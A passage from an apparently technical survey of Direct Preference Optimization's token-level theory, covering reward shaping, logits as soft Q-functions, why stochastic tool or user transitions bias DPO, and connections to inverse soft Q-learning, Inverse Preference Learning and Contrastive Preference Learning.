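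The preferences match as well, because the gap in total reward between any two responses is the same in all three cases. But the rewards for the first token differ. The terminal-only reward is the same for A and B, the log-ratio reward is higher for A, and the early reward is much higher for B. No number of comparisons between complete responses to the same prompt can distinguish the three rewards.

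### How much remains undetermined

Cao and colleagues proved that a policy determines its reward up to one free number per state. Given a policy with positive probabilities and any choice of value for each state, exactly one reward makes that policy optimal and gives the states those soft values. They assume a discount factor below 1, but text doesn't need this assumption because every response ends.

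In the example, the model chooses between two tokens at each of three prefixes (the prompt, A and B), so a reward consists of six numbers. The policy has one free probability at each prefix, and the other three numbers are the soft values of the prefixes. The soft value of the prompt is the constant β log Z(x), which already cancels in the 2023 derivation. The soft values of A and B are undetermined only because the token-level process divides each response's reward between two tokens, and they control how much of that reward comes with the first token.

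Without a KL penalty, far more rewards would be compatible with the same behavior. A policy that always produces BA is optimal whenever BA has the highest reward, regardless of the margin. With the penalty, the probabilities reflect the margins, so the compatible rewards differ only by shaping. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the exact set of compatible rewards and uses a least-squares criterion to select one. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general states and actions, where rewards can also differ on events with probability zero under the optimal policy.

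Cao and colleagues show that the optimal policies for one reward under two different discount factors, or under sufficiently different transition rules, determine that reward up to a constant. In the example, an agent that ignores the future (γ = 0) would choose each first token with equal probability under the terminal-only reward, but would choose B 11 times in 12 under the early reward. A second environment does not always help. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the reward remains ambiguous if each environment has a potential that produces the same shaped reward. Ordinary preference data for DPO involves only one transition rule (appending a token) and no discounting.

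### From rewards to Q-functions, and from Q-functions to policies

The 2024 paper also proves a one-to-one correspondence, but its Lemma 1 relates rewards to Q-functions rather than to policies. In the token-level process, each reward has exactly one optimal soft Q-function, and each Q-function belongs to exactly one reward.

The proof that different rewards have different Q-functions works backward from the ends of responses. If two rewards differ, this backward search reaches a first difference at some prefix s and token a. The rewards agree on everything after s', the prefix formed by adding a to s, so V*(s') is the same for both. Q*(s,a) is the reward plus V*(s'), so the two Q-functions must differ there. Conversely, any table of numbers Q(s,a) is the Q-function of some reward. We can construct that reward by computing the soft value V of each prefix from the table and setting r(s,a)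 = Q(s,a) − V(s'). Rafailov and colleagues note that the proof requires a process that can never return to an earlier state. Text satisfies this because prefixes only grow and form a tree.

Adding the same number to every Q-value at a prefix leaves the policy unchanged, because it multiplies all the exponentiated Q-values by the same factor, which normalization removes. So many Q-functions, and hence many rewards, lead to the same policy.

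A language model has this freedom in its logits. Suppose β is 1 and we read the logits as Q-values that include the reference policy term. Adding 1 to both logits after B changes no probability, but it raises the soft value of B by 1. The implied reward for either second token then rises by 1 and the implied reward for choosing B first falls by 1, so the total for each response stays the same. In general, adding c(s) to every logit at each prefix s shapes the reward with the potential Φ = −βc. Rafailov and colleagues identify the potential with the "free parameter" in the logits.

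*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal logits and Q-values are equal once we subtract from each its average under the optimal policy, which removes the shift. We can therefore compute advantages from the logits alone, but to compute Q-values we also need to know the shift.

Ordinary language-model training doesn't determine the shift in the logits at each prefix, because its loss depends only on probabilities. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *ShiQ* while designing a method that trains logits as Q-values. They considered a reward of zero everywhere, for which the reference policy is already optimal and training should not change it. But when they inserted the reference model's logits into the soft Bellman equation, the two sides were unequal, because the shift varies from one prefix to the next.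 Training would therefore adjust the logits to correct these harmless shifts, and could move the policy away from the reference in the process.

They solved this with potential-based shaping, rewriting the equation in terms of differences from the reference model's logits and soft values so that the starting error is zero when the reward is zero. DPO avoids the difficulty because its loss uses normalized probabilities, in which the shift cancels.

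### Log ratios can represent every class of rewards

Two rewards are equivalent if one is a shaped version of the other. By Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper, every class of equivalent rewards contains a reward of the form β log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)], for any reference policy and any β > 0. The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry model and the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of several responses.

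The proof combines earlier results. For any reward, using its soft values V* as the shaping potential produces a reward equal to the optimal policy's log ratio. Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and it leaves the preferences unchanged because the potential terms telescope. Each class contains only one such reward, since shaping lowers the soft values by Φ, and only Φ = V* makes them all zero.

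Rafailov and colleagues summarize this as DPO being able to represent "any dense reward function", meaning any reward that arrives throughout a response. This is true of classes of rewards but not of individual rewards. If labelers' choices came from the early reward in the table, a perfectly trained DPO model would have the right policy and the right preferences, but its log ratio for B as a first token would be −0.29, not 2.40. The theorem guarantees that restricting rewards to log ratios never prevents DPO from fitting preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, but it provides no way to discover which tokens earned the reward.

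### Is the result nearly empty?

According to Rafailov and colleagues, a language model is "always" the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) uses this proposition as a basis for training models to reason. One could object that the claim is uninformative about any particular model because it holds for all of them. A network with random weights qualifies, since it is optimal for the reward equal to its own log ratio. The reference model also qualifies, with a reward of zero everywhere. Neither fact depends on preference training or indicates how good the model's text is.

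The objection is correct about the existence claim. Rafailov and colleagues themselves say that the reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved" and that the real question is how to fine-tune the model so that the reward matches human preferences. Calling a model a Q-function is informative only if we can say which reward it belongs to.

Blondel and colleagues strengthen the objection in one respect by deriving the same correspondence without starting from reinforcement learning. They compare two ways of defining a distribution over responses. An energy-based model gives each complete response a score R and makes its probability proportional to exp(R). An autoregressive model, such as an ordinary language model, scores one next token at a time. The chain rule of probability converts either into the other. The probability of a next token after a given prefix is the total probability of all responses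 that begin with the prefix followed by that token, divided by the total probability of all responses that begin with the prefix.

In the example, AA and AB each have probability 10/32, so the probability of A as the first token is 20/32, or 5/8. This calculation used only addition and gave the same number as the soft Bellman equation. Taking logarithms turns these sums into log-sum-exps and produces the soft Bellman equation. Blondel and colleagues also derive a version with a reference policy, which is the equation used here with β = 1.

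Converting next-token scores to rewards takes far less computation than converting rewards to next-token scores. The first takes a number of operations proportional to the vocabulary size times the response length, or about 5 million for a vocabulary of 50,000 and a response of 100 tokens. The second takes a number proportional to the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length, which is also why computing Z(x) is infeasible. It is therefore easy to find a reward for which a given model is optimal, but training has to approximate the optimal model for a given reward.

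### How errors in the logits affect the policy

A real network only approximates the ideal logits. Blondel and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the network's distribution over responses and the ideal one is at most 2T times the largest error in any logit, where T is the maximum response length. If every logit is within ε of its ideal value, the error in each token's log-probability is at most 2ε, with at most ε from the token's own logit and at most ε from the normalizing term. Summing over at most T tokens gives the bound.

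The guarantee is weak for long responses. With 500 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, it allows a divergence of 10, an average log-probability gap equivalent to a probability ratio of about 22,000. The largest error also covers every possible prefix, including ones the model would almost never reach.

Blondel and colleagues tested the theory on two artificial languages small enough to enumerate. One had 4,096 possible sequences (8 tokens, length 4) and the other had 65,536 (4 tokens, length 8). They trained small transformers, with about 3,600 or 77,000 parameters, to match known distributions over these sequences. The energy-based models could attend to the whole sequence, and the autoregressive models only to earlier tokens. Both kinds converged to the same minimum loss, and their losses stayed close throughout training.

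The researchers also converted the energy-based model's scores into next-token logits and compared them with the autoregressive model's learned logits, after centering both sets to remove the free shift. The logits matched in the main experiments, so a network that sees only the preceding tokens can learn the values of future continuations, at least in languages of this size. The experiments do not test DPO, because the models learned from exact probabilities rather than preference pairs.

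The match failed for one kind of target distribution, in which nearly all the probability belonged to a single sequence. The KL divergence fell to zero, but the logits remained far apart. Lowering a token's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion barely changes the divergence but lowers the log probability by nearly 14. A model can therefore be an almost perfect policy while its Q-values are badly wrong for tokens it rarely chooses.

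In a lay summary of the work, the researchers write that a model which predicts the next word perfectly acts as if it had planned its whole response. The correspondence supports this claim for a perfect predictor, but they acknowledge that it does not show how hard such a predictor is to learn, since each logit has to combine a token's immediate score with the value of everything that might follow.

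### What the correspondence does determine

If a model's total log ratios match the labelers' rewards for every possible response, up to one constant per prompt, then each token's log ratio must equal the optimal soft advantage for those rewards. This is because the totals for all responses together determine how each total is divided among its tokens. The claim is conditional, so the objection about emptiness does not apply to it.

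In the example, BA and BB have total log ratios of ln(11/8) and ln(1/8). Exponentiating these and averaging over the reference policy's completions of B gives (11/8 + 1/8)/2 = 3/4, and ln(3/4) is exactly the log ratio of B as a first token. The two values match because the probabilities of everything that follows B must sum to one. A separate reward model that outputs an unrestricted score for each token has no such constraint, so it could fit the same preferences perfectly with any of the three rewards in the table.

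So labels for complete responses can, in principle, determine a meaningful score for each token, even though no labeler judged individual tokens. Researchers call this credit assignment, which means working out which choices were responsible for a good or bad result. But the condition is hard to meet because it covers every possible response, and a training set contains only a tiny fraction of them.

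### The colored summaries

Rafailov and colleagues looked for credit assignment in Pythia 2.8B, an open model, after training it with DPO on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They took a post by someone who had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and received an offer of $38,000. A correct summary mentioned the offer and called the job a great entry-level position. The researchers edited it to say the offer was "250k" and the job was a "management position".

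The researchers colored each token in both versions by its log ratio. The two false statements stood out, while the other tokens had similar values in both versions. Because the second error stood out as well, the result suggests that the first had not simply lowered the scores of all later tokens. Two examples in the appendix gave similar results. In one, the researchers inserted "busted knee" into a summary of a post about shin splints, and in the other, "iPhone" into a summary of a question about cameras.

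Accurate soft advantages would produce this pattern if labelers disliked false summaries, because a false salary lowers the expected quality of the summary as soon as it appears. But the evidence consists of three posts with errors that the researchers planted. They reported no error-detection rate and no comparison with a simpler signal, such as the reference model's probabilities, which may also be low for a salary that contradicts the post. The edits also insert tokens that a good summarizer would rarely write, and even a nearly optimal policy can have very inaccurate log ratios for rare tokens. Rafailov and colleagues describe the results as qualitative and call for a larger study.

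## Why the derivation needs deterministic transitions

When a language model writes a reply alone, each new prefix is the old prefix plus the token the model generated. In a conversation or a task with tools, a user or tool writes part of the text. After a customer-service model generates a request for an order number, the customer may send the number, a complaint or nothing. One can still compute the DPO loss on such exchanges, but it no longer follows from the soft Bellman equation.

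### The step that fails

With random transitions, the Q-function contains the average soft value of the prefixes that might come next:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V*(s') | s,a].

The optimal policy depends on Q* exactly as before, so the log ratio becomes

β log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + E[V*(s') | s,a] − V*(s).

The soft values no longer telescope. The equation for one step adds an average over possible next prefixes, while the equation for the following step subtracts the value of the prefix that actually occurred. Summing over a whole trajectory (the model's choices together with everything the environment wrote) leaves the mismatches behind:

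total reward = total log ratio + V*(prompt) + C,  where C = Σ ( V*(s') − E[V*(s') | s,a] ).

Each term of C measures how much the value of the actual next prefix exceeds the average value over the possible next prefixes at one transition. If the environment is deterministic, the actual value equals the average and C is zero. Xiong and colleagues derived this equation for models that solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, treating each whole turn by the model as one action. They write η for β and omit it in front of the log ratio in two intermediate equations, but include it in the final one.

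The derivation still holds when the prompt is random, because both responses in a pair start from the same prompt. Xie and colleagues' analysis of exploration covers any process with a random start and deterministic transitions. They doubt that the DPO loss suits random transitions without changes, because the identity between log ratios and rewards no longer holds for each trajectory.

By definition, the luck of a transition averages to zero, so C does too, whichever policy produced the trajectory. But C can be far from zero on a single trajectory. Xiong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.9, the size of C is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the next soft values. With five random transitions, each with a standard deviation of 1, that limit is about 8.9, and the typical size of C is about 2.2. When the reward gap between two responses is 2.2,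 labelers choose the better one 90% of the time.

DPO compares individual trajectories. The probability that labelers prefer one trajectory to another is the logistic function of the gap in their log ratios plus the gap in their luck, meaning how much better or worse the sampled next states were than expected. Because the logistic function is curved, averaging it over good and bad luck gives a different result from applying it to the average luck.

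### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose β is 1 and the reference policy picks one of two actions with equal probability. The safe action earns 0.5. The risky action calls a tool that succeeds half the time. The reward is 2 if the tool succeeds and −2 if it fails. The Q-values of the safe and risky actions are 0.5 and 0, so the optimal policy chooses the risky action with probability 1/(1 + e^0.5), or about 0.378.

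If we now train the model with DPO on pairs that compare the two actions and mask the tool's output, the loss includes only the log ratios of the model's own choices. Labelers prefer the safe action to the risky one with probability σ(−1.5), about 18%, when the tool succeeds, and σ(2.5), about 92%, when it fails. The average is 55%. Under the masked loss, the risky action has the same log ratio whether the tool succeeds or fails, so the loss is lowest when the model's predicted preference matches that average. This corresponds to a reward gap of 0.21 instead of 0.5, and the trained policy takes the risky action with probability 0.447.

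More data would not help, since 0.447 is already the result with unlimited pairs. Comparing a successful gamble with a failed one would not help either, because their log ratios are equal and cancel.

When luck is symmetric, with good and bad outcomes equally likely and equally large, masked DPO underestimates the gap between actions and leaves the policy too close to the reference. Asymmetric luck can reverse the ranking. Suppose the safe action always earns 0, while the risky one earns 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The risky action is worse on average (−1.1), and the optimal policy chooses it 25% of the time. But labelers prefer it in 66% of comparisons, so masked DPO chooses it at that rate. This happens because a comparison records only which trajectory won, so an outcome of −20 lowers the risky action's win rate hardly more than −5 would.

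### Why unmasked outcomes produce optimism

If the loss includes the tool's output as though the model had written it, there are three possible texts: the safe action, the risky action with a success and the risky action with a failure. If the reference model predicts the tool accurately, their reference probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Multiplying these by the exponentiated rewards and normalizing gives a policy that takes the risk with probability 0.695. The trained model also predicts that the tool will succeed 98% of the time, although the tool still fails half the time.

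The error comes from applying the formula for the model's choices to the tool's output, which the model does not choose. When the model picks the next token, it can shift probability toward good continuations, subject to a KL penalty. The soft value accounts for this with a log-sum-exp, which here gives the risky action a value of ln(½e² + ½e⁻²), about 1.33. But the model cannot shift the tool's probabilities, so the correct value is the plain average, zero. A log-sum-exp is never below the average, so unmasked DPO overvalues actions with uncertain results.

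The table shows how both errors grow with the stake, the amount that the gamble wins or loses.

| Stake | Optimal probability of taking the risk | DPO, outcome masked | DPO, outcome treated as the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.402 | 0.483 |
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.447 | 0.695 |
| 5 | 0.378 | 0.497 | 0.978 |

With a stake of 2, the optimal policy scores 0.28 (expected reward minus KL penalty), masked DPO scores 0.27 and the untrained reference scores 0.25. Unmasked DPO scores 0.07, so training made the policy worse. On pairs that compare the two actions, its training loss is still much lower than masked DPO's (0.37 against 0.69) because it can fit the labelers' choices exactly, so choosing between the two by training loss would select the worse policy.

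A smaller β makes the optimism worse. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy takes the risk less than 1% of the time, masked DPO about 11%, and unmasked DPO almost always.

The optimal policy is the same in every row, but the labelers' choices differ. With deterministic transitions, this could not happen if every finished response had the same potential, because rewards with the same optimal policy would then imply the same preferences. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the rewards that share an optimal policy. Each is the log ratio plus a potential at the current state minus the *expected* potential at the next. With stochastic transitions, the potentials do not cancel when summed along an actual trajectory, and the remainder affects the preferences.

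### Masked tool output in practice

Xiong and colleagues call their masked version multi-turn DPO. Written as chosen minus rejected, its loss is

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( S_θ(chosen) − S_θ(rejected) ) ],

where S_θ adds up β log[π_θ(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] over the model's own turns only. The model still reads the tool's output as context. (The printed formula subtracts the chosen sum from the rejected one, which would train the model toward the rejected trajectories.)

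A shorter argument gets the same loss by substituting the probability of the entire trajectory into the 2023 formula. The environment's probabilities cancel because they are the same under the trained and reference policies. Xiong and colleagues show that the resulting policy is optimal only when C is zero, so the argument doesn't justify the loss in every environment, even though it never assumes deterministic transitions. They consider C to be zero in most mathematical tool use, because the same code usually prints the same result.

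They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder problems in subjects such as algebra and geometry. Each model could take up to six turns. In each of three rounds of training, the researchers sampled 30 solutions per problem and paired one that reached the right answer with one that did not. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, with GSM8K first and MATH second.

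| Model | Before preference training | DPO, output unmasked | DPO, output masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

Masking helped every model on both tests, by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points. The researchers argue that learning to predict the interpreter's messages interferes with reasoning, especially when bad code produces long, strange messages. Without masking, training can also fit a preference by changing the model's predictions of the interpreter's output instead of the code it writes.

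These results support masking but do not test the assumption of deterministic transitions, because the experiment had no condition in which the tool behaved randomly. The masked scores also come from a version that replaced the reference policy after each round. With a fixed reference, as in the derivation, masked DPO brought Gemma-1.1 to 79.9 and 48.0, below the unmasked scores in the table.

### Which settings qualify

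A single reply meets the assumption of deterministic transitions exactly. Code execution meets it if running the same program again gives the same output, which excludes programs that read the clock, draw unseeded random numbers or sometimes hit a time limit on a busy machine. Human turns, web pages that change between visits and tools that sample their answers, such as another language model, do not meet it. Xiong and colleagues warn that their loss is biased in multi-turn chats where a person or a second model writes the replies.

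Rafailov and colleagues proposed extending DPO to branching conversations, and wrote that their derivations indicate that training on full trajectories could teach web-browsing agents to explore optimally. Their result supports this for an agent that browses a frozen copy of the web, but not for one that browses live pages or converses with people.

This matters more when the soft value varies more across possible next prefixes. If a user might give the same order number in ten different wordings, the next prefix is random but its soft value hardly varies, so C is close to zero. If the user might either give the number or leave, C can be large.

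### Random policies and random transitions

Sampling a token is also random, but that randomness comes from the policy, not the transition. Training can change the token probabilities, and the KL term penalizes the change.

In an appendix, Rafailov and colleagues make the same distinction for diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it over many steps. The state consists of the prompt, the current image and the step number. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image, which the model samples. The transition replaces the current image with it. The policy is random and the transition is deterministic, so they could again prove a one-to-one correspondence between rewards and optimal Q-functions by working back from the finished image.

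Treating the next image as an action works for diffusion because the model being trained determines the distribution of that image. Unmasked DPO treats a tool's output as an action in the same way, but this produces optimism because training cannot change how the tool behaves.

The appendix also describes a combined system in which a language model rewrites a user's request, a diffusion model generates a picture from the rewrite, and users compare only the pictures. The derivation applies if both models are being trained, because all the sampling is then part of the policy. If the image model is frozen, it is effectively a tool with random output, and a good rewrite can lose to a bad one because the image model happened to produce a worse picture from it.

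### Other deterministic processes

The token-level proof uses the fact that text never returns to an earlier prefix. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) extends DPO to deterministic processes that can revisit states and never end, with discounted rewards. Its penalty applies to the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair. The loss compares discounted sums of log ratios of occupancies, and the derivation uses determinism to simplify terms that would otherwise remain in the sum.

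This loss differs from ordinary DPO's. In text, a token's occupancy depends on the probability of every token before it, so the first token's log ratio would enter the sum again at every later position. Nika and colleagues also compared the method with learning a reward model first, and concluded that the reward model has the advantage when rewards are simple but good policies are complex, which they expect to be common in processes with many steps. They left more general processes, including random ones, as an open question.

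### Correcting for luck

For random environments, Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating C and adding it to the loss as a margin that differs from pair to pair:

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( S_θ(chosen) − S_θ(rejected) + C(chosen) − C(rejected) ) ].

In the example with a stake of 2, C is 2 for a successful gamble and −2 for a failed one. With these margins, both kinds of comparison imply the same gap of 0.5 between the actions, and DPO recovers the optimal probability of 0.378.

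Applying the correction to a real model would require training a network to predict soft values, then sampling several possible next prefixes to estimate their average. One observed outcome is not enough, because a good result could come from a good choice or from luck. Reinforcement learning researchers call a closely related difficulty the double-sampling problem, and Xie and colleagues note that deterministic transitions remove it. One can rerun the same step in a simulator, but not in a conversation with a person. The correction also requires the kind of value network that DPO was meant to avoid. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that it makes DPO less distinct from conventional reinforcement learning, and they did not implement it.

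Whether masked DPO needs a correction depends on how labelers judge trajectories. The Bradley–Terry model used so far assumes that they respond to the reward a trajectory earned. They might instead judge whether each decision was sensible when the model made it. Labelers who compared soft advantages would prefer the safe action 62% of the time, whether the gamble succeeded or failed. Masked DPO would then find the optimal policy without a correction.

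*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares the two assumptions in simulated 5-by-5 grids where some cells give a high or a low reward with equal chance. The researchers generated artificial preferences, learned a reward function from them and checked the resulting behavior. Preferences based on regret, which measures how far each decision falls short of the best one, always led to nearly optimal behavior. Preferences based on summed reward failed on all ten grids in one condition. The simulation shows that the choice of assumption matters, but it doesn't show which assumption describes real labelers, who may well blame a model for bad luck.

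Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, add that a trajectory's result depends on how well the policy that produced it subsequently acted. A learner that doesn't know the policy can mistake its poor actions for bad luck in the environment. They therefore label each trajectory with its policy, and their loss scores a decision by its expected result under that policy minus the best achievable value. They tested the method on simulated robot tasks. Kim and colleagues adapted it to language models and reported gains on mathematical reasoning and human preference data. Transitions in ordinary text of that kind are deterministic, so those gains aren't evidence about how the method handles chance in the environment.

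### Recent methods for conversations and tools

Much of the recent work on multi-turn preference training addresses other obstacles. One, identified in the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), is that the partition function, the multi-turn counterpart of Z(x), no longer cancels between two trajectories. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025), a method for dialogues with tool calls, normalizes for the number of turns when trajectories differ in length, though unequal lengths cause no trouble in the undiscounted derivation. It also subtracts a margin from the reward gap, because its designers suspected that the model learns more actively from pairs with smaller gaps. Neither change depends on whether a particular trajectory was lucky.

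Other methods choose their comparisons more carefully. *SDPO* (2025), designed for agents in social conversations, compares segments that begin at the first turn where a good and a bad session differ. The segments share any luck before that turn, but the other speaker's later replies can still differ by chance. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) also builds pairs around the point of divergence, and discards a pair if annotations show that the rejected action was correct. This filter removes some cases in which a good decision lost because of what happened later. On simulated retail support, the share of tasks with every action correct rose from 41% to 46%. The researchers credit the filter together with a change to the training prompts, so the filter's separate effect is unclear. Another of their 16 training configurations reduced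 the score on banking tasks to 0.01.

*Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) makes a related criticism, that DPO treats every turn of a failed trajectory as bad even when most were right. Its method gives more weight to the turns that caused the failure and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. But if a random event caused the failure, there may be no such turn.

*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) instead learns a reward for each turn of a conversation. On a fixed set of 400 conversations, the rewards settled early in training and were closely matched between two versions of the method. This is evidence that the rewards are stable, but rewards with an optimistic bias would also be stable. A small comparison with human labels of the best and worst turns in 32 conversations is more informative.

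Conventional reinforcement learning does not need deterministic transitions, because its value estimates average over whatever the environment does. *Turn-PPO* (2025) argues that environments outside the model's control make advantage estimates from sampled trajectories unstable, and it trains a critic that works on whole turns instead of tokens. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) trains on the future reward that follows each turn, with Llama 3.1 70B simulating the user. It fits differences in reward by regression, which random outcomes distort less than they distort a logistic loss. In the safe-or-risky example, the observed reward gaps are −1.5 and 2.5, and a least-squares fit returns their average, 0.5, which is the correct gap. But regression requires a numerical reward for every trajectory, and labelers who only say which of two trajectories they prefer do not supply one.

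## The relation to inverse soft Q-learning

Random transitions prevent the log ratios from adding up to the reward, but one can still read the reward off a Q-function. It is enough to rearrange the Bellman equation and keep the average over possible next states:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s') | s,a].

Here s can be any state, such as the position of a robot arm, and γ is the discount factor. In the two-token example, B has a Q-value of ln 6 as a first token and leads to a prefix with a value of ln 6, so its reward is zero. Robotics researchers used this equation to learn from demonstrations, and later from preferences, before Rafailov and colleagues applied it to text. Economists had worked with a version of it since the early 1990s.

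### Learning rewards from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behavior, usually an expert's, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behavior that earns a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000. The approach is useful for tasks such as scrambling an egg, which many people can demonstrate but nobody knows how to write down a reward for. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application. Google Maps inferred a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and its route recommendations improved by 16 to 24%.

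The simplest alternative is behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's action in each state. A cloned policy can go wrong once a small error takes it to a state the expert never visited. A reward still applies there, at least in principle, because it describes what the expert was trying to achieve.

Traditional methods for finding a reward use two nested loops. The outer loop proposes a reward, the inner loop runs reinforcement learning to find the best policy for it, and the outer loop then revises the reward so that the expert scores higher relative to that policy. The inner loop takes a lot of computation. Later methods trained the reward and the policy against each other at the same time, which is faster but often unstable.

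### IQ-Learn: demonstrations

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, removed the nesting by learning only a Q-function. The softmax of the Q-values gives the best policy, and the rearranged Bellman equation gives the reward, so neither needs its own network when the set of actions is finite. Their objective is to

maximize over Q:  E_expert[ φ( Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')] ) ] − (1−γ) E[V(s₀)],

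where V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a). The first expectation covers the expert's states and actions, with later ones discounted, and the factor 1 − γ puts the second term on the same scale.

If φ(x) = x, the first term is the expert's average reward, and the second is the best score any policy could achieve with that reward, where the score includes an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. Maximizing the difference finds a reward under which no policy could do much better than the expert. Many rewards satisfy this equally well, so Garg and colleagues usually choose φ(x) = x − x²/(4α), which penalizes large rewards and makes the solution unique.

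With a single demonstration of a simulated humanoid walking, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 645 for the best competing method. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. This is surprising because behavior alone determines the reward only up to one free number per state. The penalty on large rewards selects one of the compatible rewards, but it isn't guaranteed to select the true one on other tasks.

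Garg and colleagues warn that the recovered reward depends on the environment's transition rule, which makes it hard to reuse in other environments. Rawat and Rust give an example from a related method that trains a policy against a classifier. A simulated four-legged robot trained this way failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs, while a method designed to separate reward from future value let the robot learn a new crawling gait. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2025 result that IQ-Learn's loss evaluates the Bellman equation only at the expert's states and actions, which leaves Q-values undetermined everywhere else.

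### Inverse Preference Learning: comparisons

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, applied the same inversion to preferences. Their training data consist of pairs of short segments of robot behavior, with a label for the better one, and a larger collection of unlabeled behavior. They substitute Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')] for the reward in the Bradley–Terry model and fit Q directly to the labels:

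L(Q) = −E[ log σ( Σ r_Q(better) − Σ r_Q(worse) ) ] + λ × (average of r_Q²),

where r_Q is the reward implied by Q and each sum runs over one segment.

The squared term is essential because the Q-values can grow indefinitely without it. Adding 1 to every reward changes no preference between segments of equal length, but with γ = 0.99 it adds 100 to every Q-value. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the term by setting λ to zero, the score on one Hopper dataset fell from 74 to 10.

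The soft value is also hard to compute for a robot, because its actions are continuous and the log-sum-exp becomes an integral. One version of the method fits a separate value function V by minimizing the average of e^z − z − 1, where z = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/β and the actions come from the reference policy. At the minimum, e^z averages 1, which makes V the soft value. A language model satisfies this condition automatically because its next-token probabilities sum to one. The robot method can only approach it by alternating between updates to Q and V.

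The main experiments replaced this value update with a different one, to match earlier work. On six of eight simulated tasks with human preferences, the method equaled or beat a carefully tuned two-stage baseline, counting scores within 5% as equal. It used 20% fewer parameters and varied less between runs. But Hejna and Sadigh acknowledge that learning is sometimes less stable than with a fixed reward, because the implied reward and the policy both change throughout training.

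They also point out that their method reduces to DPO when each episode has only one action. In that case there is no next state, so the reward equals Q, and the value of the prompt cancels as it does in the 2023 derivation.

### Contrastive Preference Learning: comparisons explained by regret

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) assumes that labelers compare clips of behavior by regret, which measures how far the decisions fall short of the best available ones, rather than by summed reward. For example, suppose two short clips show cars that haven't reached their destination, one driving toward it and the other driving away. If only arrival earns a reward, both clips have a total reward of zero, so the summed-reward account predicts that labelers are equally likely to prefer either. Most people would prefer the first clip, as the regret account predicts, because driving toward the destination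 is the better decision.

The negative of regret is the discounted sum of optimal advantages. In reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, each optimal advantage equals β times the log-probability of the action under the optimal policy. The method therefore puts the policy straight into the Bradley–Terry model:

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( Σ γ^t β log π_θ(a_t|s_t) over the better segment − the same sum over the worse one ) ].

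When a KL penalty replaces the entropy bonus, log ratios replace the log-probabilities. Training is ordinary supervised learning and doesn't require a value function or recovering a reward. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) justifies the approach on the grounds that summed rewards have been criticized as a poor description of human preferences, and that the reinforcement learning stage of the usual method is computationally difficult.

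### Why both accounts give the DPO loss

For a stretch of text from prefix s₀ to prefix s_k, without discounting, the sum of the soft advantages is

Σ A* = Σ r + V*(s_k) − V*(s₀).

The summed-reward account uses only the first term on the right, while the regret account uses all three. For two complete responses to the same prompt, the soft values cancel, as in the DPO derivation, so both accounts predict the same preference probabilities. For example, both predict that BA beats AA in 11 of 21 comparisons. Ordinary DPO data therefore cannot show which account is correct, and the trained policy doesn't depend on which one is.

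Summed reward and regret give different predictions for unfinished responses. If labelers compared only the first tokens A and B in the example, summed reward would predict that each wins with probability 1/2, since neither token has received any reward. Regret would predict that A wins with probability σ(ln(5/3)), or 5/8. The predictions also differ when the responses answer different prompts or when the environment is random. In all these cases, the log ratios match the labelers' choices exactly if labelers judge by regret. This is why Rafailov and colleagues describe *Contrastive Preference Learning* as a form of direct alignment for general decision processes, while their own derivation covers only text.

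But regret is hard for labelers to judge. To judge an unfinished proof by regret, they need some idea of how well the best continuation would turn out. Without that knowledge, they might respond to visible progress or fluent text instead.

### The log-ratio identity in earlier work

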